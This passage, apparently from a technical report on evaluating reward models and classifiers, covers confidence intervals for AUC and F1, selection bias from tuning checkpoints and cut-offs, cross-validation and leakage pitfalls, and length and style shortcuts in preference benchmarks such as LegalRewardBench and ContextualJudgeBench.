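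*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) calls this the Wilson indirect method. It compares the method with a Wilson interval calculated directly for F1, a Wald interval and the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. It recommends either Wilson method for test sets of up to 100 items, as both had better coverage and lengths than the others. MCC doesn't reduce to a single proportion in this way, so developers usually bootstrap it, which has the weakness described above.

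### The standard error of AUC

The AUC of 0.75 comes from 400 pairs, which sounds like plenty of data. But each disliked answer belongs to forty of those pairs, and a single disliked answer with a very high score can spoil all forty. Hanley and McNeil (1982) gave a formula for the standard error that takes this overlap into account, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*:

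$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $A$ is the AUC, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of liked and disliked answers. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random liked answers both score above one random disliked answer, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one liked answer scores above two disliked ones. With $A = 0.75$, $Q_1$ is 0.60 and $Q_2$ is 0.643, so

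$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.1875 + 39 \times 0.0375 + 9 \times 0.0804}{400}} = 0.077$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC runs from 0.60 to 0.90. The formula is approximate because its expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume a particular distribution of scores. If the developer treats thumbs-down as the positive class, the AUC stays at 0.75, but the formula's standard error rises to 0.096. A safe summary would be that the standard error is between 0.08 and 0.10.

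The size of the rarer class also limits the precision of AUC. In the first version of the calculation, adding unlimited thumbs-up to a set with ten thumbs-down would reduce the standard error to 0.061. Adding ten thumbs-down instead would reduce it almost as far, to 0.063.

The main alternative, by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), estimates the standard error from the scores themselves and assumes no particular distribution. It is the default in Stata's *roctab*, a command in a widely used statistics program. For each liked answer, the method works out the share of disliked answers that score lower. For each disliked answer, it works out the share of liked answers that score higher. If these shares have variances $S_+$ and $S_-$, then

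$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{S_+}{n_+} + \frac{S_-}{n_-}}$$

The ten answers from the previous section, of which people liked eight, had an AUC of 0.94. Seven liked answers scored above both disliked ones, and the eighth scored above only one. One disliked answer therefore scored below 7/8 of the liked answers, and the other scored below all of them. DeLong's formula gives a standard error of 0.088, and half of the variance comes from those two fractions, 7/8 and 1. If the classifier had ordered every pair correctly, every fraction would be 1 and the standard error would be zero. DeLong's method can therefore understate the uncertainty as much as the bootstrap does when the AUC is close to 1 and the sample is small.

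Testing whether a classifier ranks better than chance requires a different standard error. GraphPad, the maker of the statistics program Prism, explains that Prism calculates the p-value as if the true AUC were 0.5. With $A = 0.5$, Hanley and McNeil's formula simplifies to

$$SE_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+\,n_-}} = \sqrt{\frac{51}{4800}} = 0.103$$

A scorer with no skill will have an AUC above 0.67 about one time in twenty. It would reach the example's AUC of 0.75 less than one time in a hundred, which agrees with the evidence from the confusion matrix. With 45 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, the one-in-twenty threshold is 0.73. The example's classifier ranks answers better than chance, but fifty ratings are too few to distinguish a poor ranker with an AUC of 0.60 from an excellent one with 0.90.

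### Meta's heart classifier

Han and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.85 for their heart classifier on 5,000 conversations. The precision of that figure depends on how many of those conversations had hearts, a number missing from their evaluation appendix. Class proportions affect the standard error of AUC, though not its expected value.

The table applies Hanley and McNeil's formula to two possible mixes. These standard errors are arithmetic, not results that Han and colleagues published.

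| Assumed share of hearts | Hearts | No hearts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the training data | 500 | 4,500 | 0.011 |
| 0.1%, as in live use | 5 | 4,995 | 0.11 |

With 500 hearts, the AUC would have a 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.87. With five hearts, the usual formula would give 0.64 to 1.06, although AUC can't exceed 1. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back gives 0.52 to 0.97, so the classifier could be anywhere from almost useless to excellent.

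The 10% mix seems more likely, since Han and colleagues would have had little reason to test on five hearts. They also have separate evidence that the scores are informative. When they scored the replies of ten versions of Meta's chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. Ten versions is also a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is 0.80 to 0.99 if the versions can be treated as independent. Even the lower limit is high, but it applies to average scores for whole chatbots, not to the ranking of individual replies.

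### Several ratings from one user

All these formulas assume that the ratings are independent. Users who rate one answer often rate several, and a classifier that misjudges a user's taste will tend to be wrong about that user repeatedly. Suppose each user contributes $m$ ratings, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the classifier's being right about one of a user's ratings and its being right about another. The variance of the accuracy is then larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

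$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If the fifty ratings came from ten users with five ratings each, and the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The fifty ratings then carry as much information about accuracy as about 23 independent ones (50/2.2). Using 23 in Wilson's formula widens the interval for accuracy from 0.67–0.89 to about 0.60–0.91.

The problem is worse when some users leave many more ratings than others. If one user left 23 of the fifty ratings and nine others left three each, $m$ in the formula becomes the average number of ratings per user, with each user weighted by how many ratings they left, which is 12.2. The design effect is then 4.4, and the fifty ratings are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. Thumbs-down ratings may be especially prone to this because one annoyed user can leave many in a single conversation.

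Having several answers to one prompt also makes the effective sample smaller than the number of labels. Landesberg's mathematics data has 32 answers to each of 512 problems, and 30% of the label variance is between problems, so labels for the same problem have a correlation of 0.3. This gives a design effect of 10.3 for the average share of right answers, which means the 16,384 labels estimate that average about as precisely as 1,600 independent labels would.

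Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for evaluations like these. This method adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster (a user or a prompt) and measures how much the totals vary between clusters. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for such analyses, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent examples. The method also needs a reasonable number of clusters, so with only ten users, even the wider interval is a rough estimate.

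### Can an AI judge supply more labels?

A developer with fifty human ratings could ask a language model to label another thousand answers. Treating those labels as human ratings would narrow every interval, but possibly around the wrong value. In one of Arawjo's examples, a panel of six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics. Its agreement with human raters was substantial by the usual convention, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.66. Yet the panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47).

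A technique called prediction-powered inference uses the human ratings to estimate the judge's average error, subtracts it, and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in the interval. When Arawjo applied it to the essays with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the false difference disappeared. The gain over using the human ratings alone is modest unless the judge is very good. With $N_{\text{lab}}$ human ratings among $N$ answers that the judge scored, and a correlation of $\rho$ between judge and people, the effective number of human ratings is

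$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

If $\rho^2$ is 0.4, the lowest value at which Arawjo considers the technique worthwhile, fifty ratings among a thousand answers are as informative as about 81 without it. If $\rho^2$ is 0.2, they are as informative as about 62, and in some simulations at that level there was almost no gain.

The method also requires that the answers people rate be chosen at random. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings aren't, because users decide which answers to rate. The correction would therefore extend the bias in those ratings to all thousand answers. To use the method properly, the developer would have to draw answers at random and ask people to rate them.

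## How much does choosing the threshold or checkpoint on the same data inflate the score?

The intervals in the previous section hold for one classifier that the developer fixed before looking at the fifty ratings. But developers often save many checkpoints, score each of them on the validation set and report the best. The best score is usually due partly to chance, so on average it is higher than the same checkpoint would get on new ratings, an effect called selection bias.

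Suppose $k$ checkpoints all have the same true score $\mu$, and their measured scores scatter around it independently, in a bell curve with standard error $\sigma$. The highest of them averages

$$\mu + e_k\,\sigma$$

where $e_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. For a model that ranks answers at random, the standard error of AUC on 40 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down is 0.103. The best of twenty such models therefore has an average AUC of 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.103 = 0.69. For twenty checkpoints with a true accuracy of 0.80, the formula gives a best accuracy of 0.91. The exact binomial calculation, used in the table, gives 0.90.

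| Independent checkpoints | Best AUC (true value 0.50) | Best accuracy (true value 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

Selecting the best score on the same data also makes significance tests unreliable. A scorer with no skill has an AUC above 0.67 about 5% of the time, but the best of twenty independent scorers with no skill exceeds 0.67 in 64% of cases.

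Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.8$, the best of twenty checkpoints has an average AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.69 if the scores were independent, and an average accuracy of about 0.85 instead of 0.90. Scores from runs with different settings or training data are less correlated, so choosing among those runs inflates the score more.

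Checkpoints also differ in true quality. Suppose the true accuracies of twenty checkpoints have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and independent measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.057. The checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy then has an average measured accuracy of about 0.91 and an average true accuracy of about 0.81. Choosing it is still sensible because it is, on average, a little better than a random checkpoint, but only about a ninth of its measured lead over the mean comes from higher true accuracy.

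Too much tuning can even make the model worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated a thousand artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's settings on each one, step by step, to reduce its cross-validation error, an estimate from data left out of each fit. That estimate kept falling, but the average error on new data fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because later steps fitted the settings to quirks of the 64 examples. They found that such effects are often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They also argue that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias in a score used for selection, and a score that depends on ten thumbs-down has high variance.

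### Tuning the cut-off for F1

Developers often choose the cut-off on the validation set too, by trying many values and keeping the one with the highest F1. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy prove that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

In a large sample, calling one more answer "liked" raises F1 if the answer's probability $s$ of being liked is greater than $F_1/2$, half the current F1. The denominator of F1, $2TP + FP + FN$, equals the number of real positives plus the number of positive predictions, so the extra prediction adds 1 to it. The prediction also adds $2s$ on average to the numerator, $2TP$. F1 therefore rises if $2s > F_1$.

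A model with no information does best by calling everything positive, and this rule sets its cut-off at $p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the base rate. With 80% thumbs-up, the cut-off is 0.444, which is below the 0.80 that the model gives every answer.

In the fifty-rating example, a developer who tries every cut-off and keeps the best one gets an F1 of at least 0.889, because accepting every answer gives that score. Even with random scores, the tuned F1 exceeds 0.889 about one time in four, when enough of the lowest-scoring answers are disliked. A tuned F1 of 0.90 on these ratings is therefore very weak evidence of skill.

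Lipton and colleagues assigned subject tags to biomedical articles, setting a separate cut-off for each of the 26,853 possible tags to maximise the average F1 over all tags. The model had almost no information about some rare tags, so the best cut-offs for those were close to zero. As a result, it applied one such tag, "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

When the positive class is rare, chance can also push the cut-off too high. If the top-scoring example happens to be positive, accepting only that example may give a better F1 than accepting everything. By their approximation, this can happen in samples smaller than $(1-b)/b^2$, where $b$ is the share of positives. That limit is 9,900 examples when 1% are positive, and about a million at the 0.1% rate of hearts on Meta's messages.

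Tuning is still worthwhile when there is enough data. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested several classifiers on 100,000 examples from an artificial, highly imbalanced dataset. The best F1 without tuned cut-offs was 58.0%. Tuning raised two classifiers to 67.5%, the highest F1 possible on those data, but logistic regression stayed below 57%.

### A detector tested on 44 benchmarks

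*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) measured both effects on real data, using a commercial model called Jev. Jev reads an exchange with a chatbot and gives the probability that it contains a failure such as flattery, deception or a leak of private data. It isn't a reward model, and the study didn't use its scores to train anything. But like a reward model trained on binary preferences, it is a yes/no classifier, and on several of the tests the positive class, "failure", is the more common one, as "liked" is in thumbs-up data.

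The study covered 44 benchmarks with a total of 7,193 items. Six benchmarks had fewer than five items in the rarer class (one had 60 failures in 60 items, and another had none in 50), so Guo and colleagues left them out of every summary. On 31 of the remaining benchmarks, Jev answered a standard yes/no question about the failure, with a median AUC of 0.886.

On 8 of the 31 tests, its F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 was no better than flagging every item would achieve. On three of those eight, its AUC was at least 0.95, so the ranking was excellent and only the cut-off was wrong. For example, on a test of whether a chatbot had been tricked into granting access, tuning the cut-off raised F1 from 0.095 to 0.928. To avoid inflating this gain, Guo and colleagues chose the cut-off on one half of the items and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves.

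Even with a tuned cut-off, four benchmarks stayed at or below the score for flagging everything. They had between 7 and 27 negatives each:

| Benchmark | Negatives | Positives | AUC | F1, cut-off 0.5 | F1, tuned cut-off | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycophancyEval (answers) | 27 | 123 | 0.540 | 0.640 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| LLM-AggreFact (multi-turn) | 9 | 139 | 0.617 | 0.841 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
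| Reference letters | 13 | 30 | 0.678 | 0.125 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
| Workplace scenes | 7 | 37 | 0.886 | 0.318 | 0.880 | 0.914 |

On SycophancyEval, Jev ranked the items hardly better than chance, and tuning the cut-off raised its F1 to exactly that of the constant predictor, as we would expect from the proof. The workplace scenes, with 37 positives and 7 negatives, are the closest match to the fifty-rating example. Jev ranked them well, and tuning nearly tripled its F1, but flagging every scene would still have scored higher. Seven negatives, split between two halves, are too few to choose a reliable cut-off.

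Choosing the cut-off on ten random items and testing on the rest raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793, most of the way to the 0.822 from tuning on half the data. Most of the gain came from a few benchmarks on which Jev's probabilities were far too low. On the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, tuning on ten labels lowered F1 by 0.025. Thumbs-up data has a further problem. When 80% of ratings are thumbs-up, 11% of random sets of ten contain no thumbs-down, so accepting everything gives a perfect F1 on those ten.

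The study also measured the inflation from choosing among questions. For each benchmark, Guo and colleagues had between 15 and 40 ways of questioning Jev and combining its answers. They picked the best on one half of the items and scored it on the other, then compared that with the best score anyone could have picked on the second half. The median difference was 0.014 for AUC and 0.039 for F1. These are small because the questions were similar and many of the benchmarks were fairly large. On the reference letters and workplace scenes, with 43 and 44 items, the inflation in AUC reached 0.13. (Each half had only about 22 items, so choosing on the full set would probably inflate the score less.)

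Even a small inflation can exceed the improvement a developer is trying to measure. Questions written specially for each benchmark beat the standard questions by a median of 0.006 in AUC (interval −0.004 to 0.015) when scored on the halves of the data not used to choose them. Choosing and scoring the special questions on the same items would have overstated their AUC by 0.008.

### Cross-validation with few thumbs-down

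When there are only a few hundred ratings, setting aside half of them leaves little data for training. Cross-validation uses every rating for both training and testing. It divides the ratings into $k$ groups, called folds, and trains $k$ models, each on all folds but one. Each model then makes predictions for the fold it has not seen. The earlier dataset of 300 ratings has 240 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Holding out fifty ratings leaves ten thumbs-down to test on, while cross-validation tests on all sixty. If the models correctly identify 60% of disliked answers, the standard error of that percentage falls from 0.155 to about 0.063. In practice it is a little higher than 0.063 because the models share training data.

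The folds can be too small. If a developer had only the fifty ratings and divided them at random into ten folds of five, about three of the folds would contain no thumbs-down, and AUC and balanced accuracy would be undefined in those folds. Stratified cross-validation, which keeps the same mix in every fold, would put exactly one thumbs-down in each, so the accuracy on thumbs-down in any fold would be either 0 or 1.

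This matters most for F1, because the folds can be combined in several ways. Suppose ten stratified folds produce the same fifty predictions as before, with thumbs-down as the positive class. In six folds, the model correctly rejects the one disliked answer but also wrongly rejects one liked answer, so each fold has an F1 of 0.667. In the other four, it misses the disliked answer and rejects nothing.

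| How the developer combines the folds | F1 |
|---|---|
| Average over ten folds, counting the four failures as 0 | 0.40 |
| Add up the counts, then compute F1 once | 0.545 |
| Average over the six folds where precision is defined | 0.667 |

Published F1 scores for the same predictions can vary widely depending on how the cross-validation folds are combined. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) showed this with real text classifiers. In one task with 15 positives among 1,504 documents, averaging F1 over four folds gave 69%, computing F1 from the average precision and recall gave 73%, and computing it from the pooled counts gave 58%. In another task, one fold had no positive predictions. The average F1 was 67% with that fold counted as zero and 89% with it left out.

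They simulated cross-validation a million times, using classifiers whose true F1 they knew, to find out which method is right. Only pooling the counts across folds was almost unbiased. Leaving out the folds where F1 is undefined raises the score, since the classifier did badly on those folds. Counting them as zero and averaging lowers it, because losing one of a fold's few true positives reduces F1 by more than gaining one increases it.

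For AUC, however, Forman and Scholz recommend computing it in each fold and averaging the results, because each fold has its own model and one model may give generally higher scores than another. In their example, with 38 positives, the four folds had AUCs between 87% and 96% and an average of 92%, but ranking all the scores in a single list gave an AUC of 80%.

Pooling the predictions into a single list can even give a constant predictor an AUC of 0. Suppose a developer leaves out one of the fifty ratings at a time and predicts the share of likes among the other 49. The prediction is 39/49 = 0.796 when the left-out answer was liked and 40/49 = 0.816 when it was disliked, so every disliked answer scores above every liked one.

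Averaging AUC over folds uses far fewer pairs than computing it once on the full set, but loses little precision. Ten folds, each with four thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, contain 40 pairs in total, compared with 400 in the full set. For random scores, the standard error of the averaged AUC is 0.112, against 0.103 for a single model tested on all 50 examples.

### The same prompt or user on both sides

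Dividing ratings at random assumes that they are independent. If a user has left several thumbs-down, some will usually land in the training folds and others in the test fold. The classifier can then learn to associate that user's favourite subject or turn of phrase with a thumbs-down, which raises its test score but doesn't help it predict a new user's ratings. The same leakage occurs when two answers to one prompt, or two nearly identical answers, are split between the training and test folds. Forman and Scholz regard leakage, including from near-duplicates, as a more common problem than the choice of formula for F1.

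Guo and colleagues compared splitting by response with splitting by prompt, using 1,360 chatbot responses that people had rated for harmfulness. The responses answered only 39 prompts. Guo and colleagues chose the best of six questions for Jev on half the data, then used the other half to compare Jev's agreement with people to that of an existing automatic scorer. When responses were split individually, Jev's lead in kappa was 0.055, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.096. When all responses to a prompt were kept in the same half, the lead fell only slightly, to 0.046, but the interval widened to between −0.024 and 0.090, which includes zero. A classifier trained on the responses could gain much more from leakage, since this study only selected among six fixed questions.

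Assigning whole users or prompts to folds fixes this, but it can conflict with stratification. If all ten thumbs-down came from four users, at most four folds can contain a thumbs-down. A developer may have to use fewer folds or accept that the proportion of thumbs-down differs between them.

### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't remove selection bias. If a developer cross-validates twenty settings and reports the best result, that result is the highest of twenty noisy scores. A similar error occurs when someone uses the whole dataset to pick the most useful features before cross-validating the model. As *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains, cross-validation can't measure the effect of that selection because the selection happened outside the folds.

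Cawley and Talbot recommend treating selection as part of training and repeating it every time the model is fitted to new data. In nested cross-validation, the developer sets aside one outer fold and runs a complete inner cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the settings, the checkpoint and the cut-off. The developer then trains a model with those choices and uses it to predict the ratings in the outer fold. After repeating this for every outer fold, the developer has predicted each rating with a model that was trained and selected without it.

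The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the computation it requires. With five outer folds, five inner folds and twenty settings, selection takes 500 training runs and the outer models take five more. Choosing and training the final model on all the data takes another 101. At ten minutes a run, the total is about four days, compared with 17 hours for ordinary cross-validation. A developer can cut this time sharply by freezing the language model, storing its internal representation of each answer once and training only a small final layer.

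The result describes the procedure rather than the particular model the developer will use, because the five outer models may have different settings and cut-offs. It also tends to be slightly pessimistic, because each outer model trained on only 80% of the data. Nesting can't make up for having too few thumbs-down. With the fifty ratings alone, the five outer folds have two thumbs-down each and the inner folds have one or two, so the choices made inside the loop will be close to random. If the developer changes the method after a disappointing result and reruns the whole procedure, the outer folds become a validation set too.

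## Do datasets of paired comparisons have the same problem?

Not in the same form. Every pair contains one preferred answer and one rejected one, so neither label can outnumber the other. A reward model with random scores puts the preferred answer higher in half of the pairs on average. A judge that reads both answers and always picks the first also gets 50%, as long as the developer shuffles their order. (Fifty pairs are still very few, since a model with no skill gets at least 32 of them right about 3% of the time.)

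But a model can beat 50% without judging quality. If the preferred answer in most pairs is the longer one, or the one people saw second, a rule that uses only that feature will score well, much as always predicting "liked" does on thumbs-up data.

### Ties

A constant predictor ties on every pair, so its pairwise accuracy depends on how the developer counts ties. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give half credit:

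$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_j,y_j^{w}) > r(x_j,y_j^{l})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_j,y_j^{w}) = r(x_j,y_j^{l})\big]\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Franzone and colleagues use a stricter formula that counts ties as wrong. Ties can also count as right by accident, for example if the code picks the first answer when scores are equal and the data file always lists the preferred answer first.

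| Ties count as | Constant predictor | GPT-5 on Chatbot Arena answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0% | about 22% |
| Half right | 50% | 55% |
| Right | 100% | about 88% |

The last column uses Landesberg's finding that two thirds of GPT-5's pairs within a prompt were ties. Most reward models produce scores with many decimal places that rarely tie, so the rule matters mainly for judges that give whole-number scores.

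### Preferring the latest answer

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded crowd workers' mouse and eye movements while they questioned chatbots. In one task, workers saw one answer at a time and said whether they preferred it to the previous one. They favoured the current answer 70% of the time. A model that always predicted "current" would therefore have an accuracy of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82, with "current" as the positive class.

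Chang and colleagues discarded some of the majority class to balance the classes, leaving 248 comparisons. Their best model, which used mouse and gaze data, was 62.9% accurate on these. If it was about equally accurate on both classes, it would also have been about 63% accurate on the original mix, seven points below the rule.

Shuffling the answers hides their order from the model, but it doesn't remove the effect of order on the labels. Suppose workers chose the current answer automatically 40% of the time and otherwise judged on merit, with either answer equally likely to be better. They would choose the current answer 70% of the time, and a model that always picked the better answer would match only 80% of the labels. Some of the preference for the current answer may have been deserved, though, because the two answers responded to different questions and workers could ask better questions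 as they went along.

### Length as the majority class

Suppose the developer in the fifty-rating example collects fifty pairs instead, and people prefer the longer answer in 40. The reward model agrees with their choice on 34 of those 40 pairs and on 6 of the other 10.

| | Longer answer preferred (40) | Shorter answer preferred (10) | Overall | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 34 right | 6 right | 80% | 72.5% |
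| Always choose the longer | 40 right | 0 right | 80% | 50% |

The same arithmetic applies to paired comparisons as to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the longer answer wins in a share $q$ of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer answer has an accuracy of $q$, so $q$ corresponds to the base rate. Averaging the accuracy on pairs where the longer answer wins and the accuracy on pairs where the shorter one wins works like balanced accuracy, and gives this rule a score of 50%.

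How large is $q$ in real data? Published averages suggest that it is usually above one half. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers in several public datasets, in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process:

| Dataset | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 82.2 | 73.6 | 12% |
| HelpSteer | 116.4 | 89.3 | 30% |
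| UltraFeedback | 279.5 | 211.1 | 32% |

People judged the first two datasets and GPT-4 judged the third. The average difference in length doesn't determine how often the longer answer is preferred. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer in one pair and 10 tokens shorter in each of two others, it is 60 tokens longer on average, but always choosing the longer answer would be right for only one of the three pairs.

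*PIKA* (2025) comes closer to measuring the rule itself, though for one reward model's choices rather than people's. Given five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, the model picked the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. If both followed bell curves, the longer of two random answers would have the higher score about 60% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a weak relationship between length and preference, and concluded that length alone can't separate chosen from rejected answers.

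Length can also be a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. Rejected answers are more often short in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which defends this on the grounds that detail matters in long-form writing. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer even when they weren't safer. Yet in experiments by Bu and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), balancing the lengths in the training data lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

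Testing on pairs where the shortcut fails can expose it. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Always choosing the longer answer scores 0% on this test, but always choosing the shorter one scores 100%, so a high score is convincing only if the model also does well on pairs where the longer answer won.

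### Length-balanced legal pairs

Franzone and colleagues found a strong length pattern in the pairs they built for their benchmark, LegalRewardBench. For each of 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, they assembled six sets of legal passages, three with the passage needed to answer the question and three without. Four language models answered the question from each set. Another model labelled the 2,400 answers, and a fixed rule turned the labels into 1,220 pairs, with 940 for training, 124 for development and 156 for testing.

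| Kind of pair | Pairs | Preferred answer, tokens | Rejected answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence present, an attempt beats a refusal | 610 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
| Evidence present, one attempt beats another | 263 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Evidence missing, a refusal beats an attempt | 347 | 11.9 | 104.3 |

If refusals were always shorter than attempts, choosing the longer answer would be right on all 610 pairs in the first row and about half of the 263 in the second, for an overall accuracy of 61%.

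Scoring answers by the sum of their tokens' log probabilities adds its own bias against long answers, because every token contributes a negative number. An 11-token refusal averaging −2 per token totals −22, while a 94-token answer averaging −1 totals −94, even though its tokens were more probable on average. For LegalRewardBench, Franzone and colleagues therefore divided the total by the number of tokens.

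They also used Ministral-8B, the model they were going to train, to make the short answers longer. Training on the rewritten legal pairs and 1,600 general pairs raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 84.9%, compared with only 66.0% when they used the original legal pairs instead.

The improvement is too large to be chance. On the 280 development and test pairs combined, the Wilson intervals for accuracy are 53.4% to 64.9% before training and 80.4% to 88.7% after. On the 156 test pairs alone, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 91.7%, with Wilson intervals of 49% to 64% and 86% to 95%. All of these intervals are too narrow, because the 280 pairs came from only about 20 questions. If results for the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the 280 pairs would carry about as much information as 122 independent ones, and the combined interval after training would widen to roughly 78% to 90%, still far above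 the accuracy before training.

It is much less clear what the model learned. Franzone and colleagues also rewrote the test pairs, using the same prompts and model, so the training and test pairs shared whatever quirks the rewriting introduced. Their breakdown of computing use includes rewriting the training and test pairs but not the development pairs. Subtracting the test results from the combined results implies that accuracy rose by only 14 points on the development pairs, from 63% to 77%, compared with 35 points on the test pairs. Perhaps the development pairs kept their original wording, although a different choice of questions could also explain some of the gap.

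The rewriting changed which answers were refusals as well as how long the answers were. When the evidence was present, the rejected answer had usually been a short refusal, and Ministral-8B replaced it with a confident answer that ignored the passages. After this, nearly all the remaining refusals were preferred answers, so a model could get those pairs right by always favouring a refusal, without checking whether the passages answered the question. The rewritten test also barely measures whether a model penalises needless refusals, which 91 of its 156 pairs were originally meant to test.

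There is some reason to suspect a shortcut of this kind. Razin and colleagues compared reward models that score answers by the probability of the text, as Ministral-8B does, with models that have a separate scoring layer. The first type relied more on the exact wording, and its accuracy often fell more when answers were paraphrased or translated.

A better check is ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark whose pairs Franzone and colleagues didn't rewrite. Ministral-8B's accuracy on its 373 test pairs was 56.8% before training, 73.7% after training that included the original legal pairs, and 72.7% after training that included the rewritten ones instead. The 73.7% is slightly inflated because it was the best result among several settings tried on those same test pairs. Length balancing therefore made no detectable difference on this benchmark, although it made a large one on the rewritten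 legal test.

### Narrow intervals and a style shortcut

Using more pairs reduces sampling error. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 767 pairs about arts and entertainment, 989 about lifestyle and 1,074 about society. Each pair belongs to a different user, and the Wilson intervals extend only about 3 percentage points either side of each accuracy. They are narrow enough to show that InternLM2-7B, which scored 75% on the society pairs, really did better than the 20-billion-parameter version, which scored 67%.

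However, 50% can be the wrong baseline even when the interval is narrow. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one to meet a user's personal criteria and the other to avoid them. The reward models saw no information about the user in the main test, yet most were 60% to 75% accurate. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what most people want from an answer. Their human raters also gave the rejected answers lower marks for general helpfulness, 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred answers.

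Preferred and rejected answers also differed in style. Simple classifiers using only features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" told them apart with 61% to 65% accuracy. Ma and colleagues consider this too low for style to be a reliable shortcut. But these classifiers appear to have classified answers one at a time, and picking the preferred answer from a pair is easier. If their scores followed bell curves, a classifier with 65% accuracy on single answers would order about 71% of pairs correctly, which is as good as many of the reward models.

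The classifiers had the advantage of training on this benchmark, so their success doesn't prove that the reward models used the same cues. When Ma and colleagues had every answer paraphrased, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. The models evidently didn't depend on exact wording, but they could still have relied on length or layout, which a paraphrase may preserve.

### Weak categories

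Benchmarks often combine several kinds of pair, and overall accuracy weights each kind by its number of pairs. Of the 156 test pairs in LegalRewardBench, 138 are about when to refuse, 12 about faithfulness to the passages, 4 about legal correctness and 2 about completeness. A model that got every refusal pair right and all the others wrong would be 88% accurate.

The refusal pairs form two categories, so averaging all five categories equally would give this model 40%. That average would show the weakness, but the two completeness pairs would account for a fifth of it. Even if a model gets both right, the Wilson interval for completeness is 34% to 100%. *Long-form RewardBench* has roughly 200 to 400 samples in each category. With 200 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the interval extends about 6 points either side.

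ContextualJudgeBench has categories of similar size, and Ministral-8B's results varied widely between them. The table shows four of the eight, with the training that used the rewritten legal pairs:

| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of answers | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Conciseness of answers | 82.0% | 96.0% |
| Refusal, evidence present | 74.4% | 93.0% |
| Refusal, evidence missing | 30.0% | 78.0% |
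| Overall, all eight categories | 56.8% | 72.7% |

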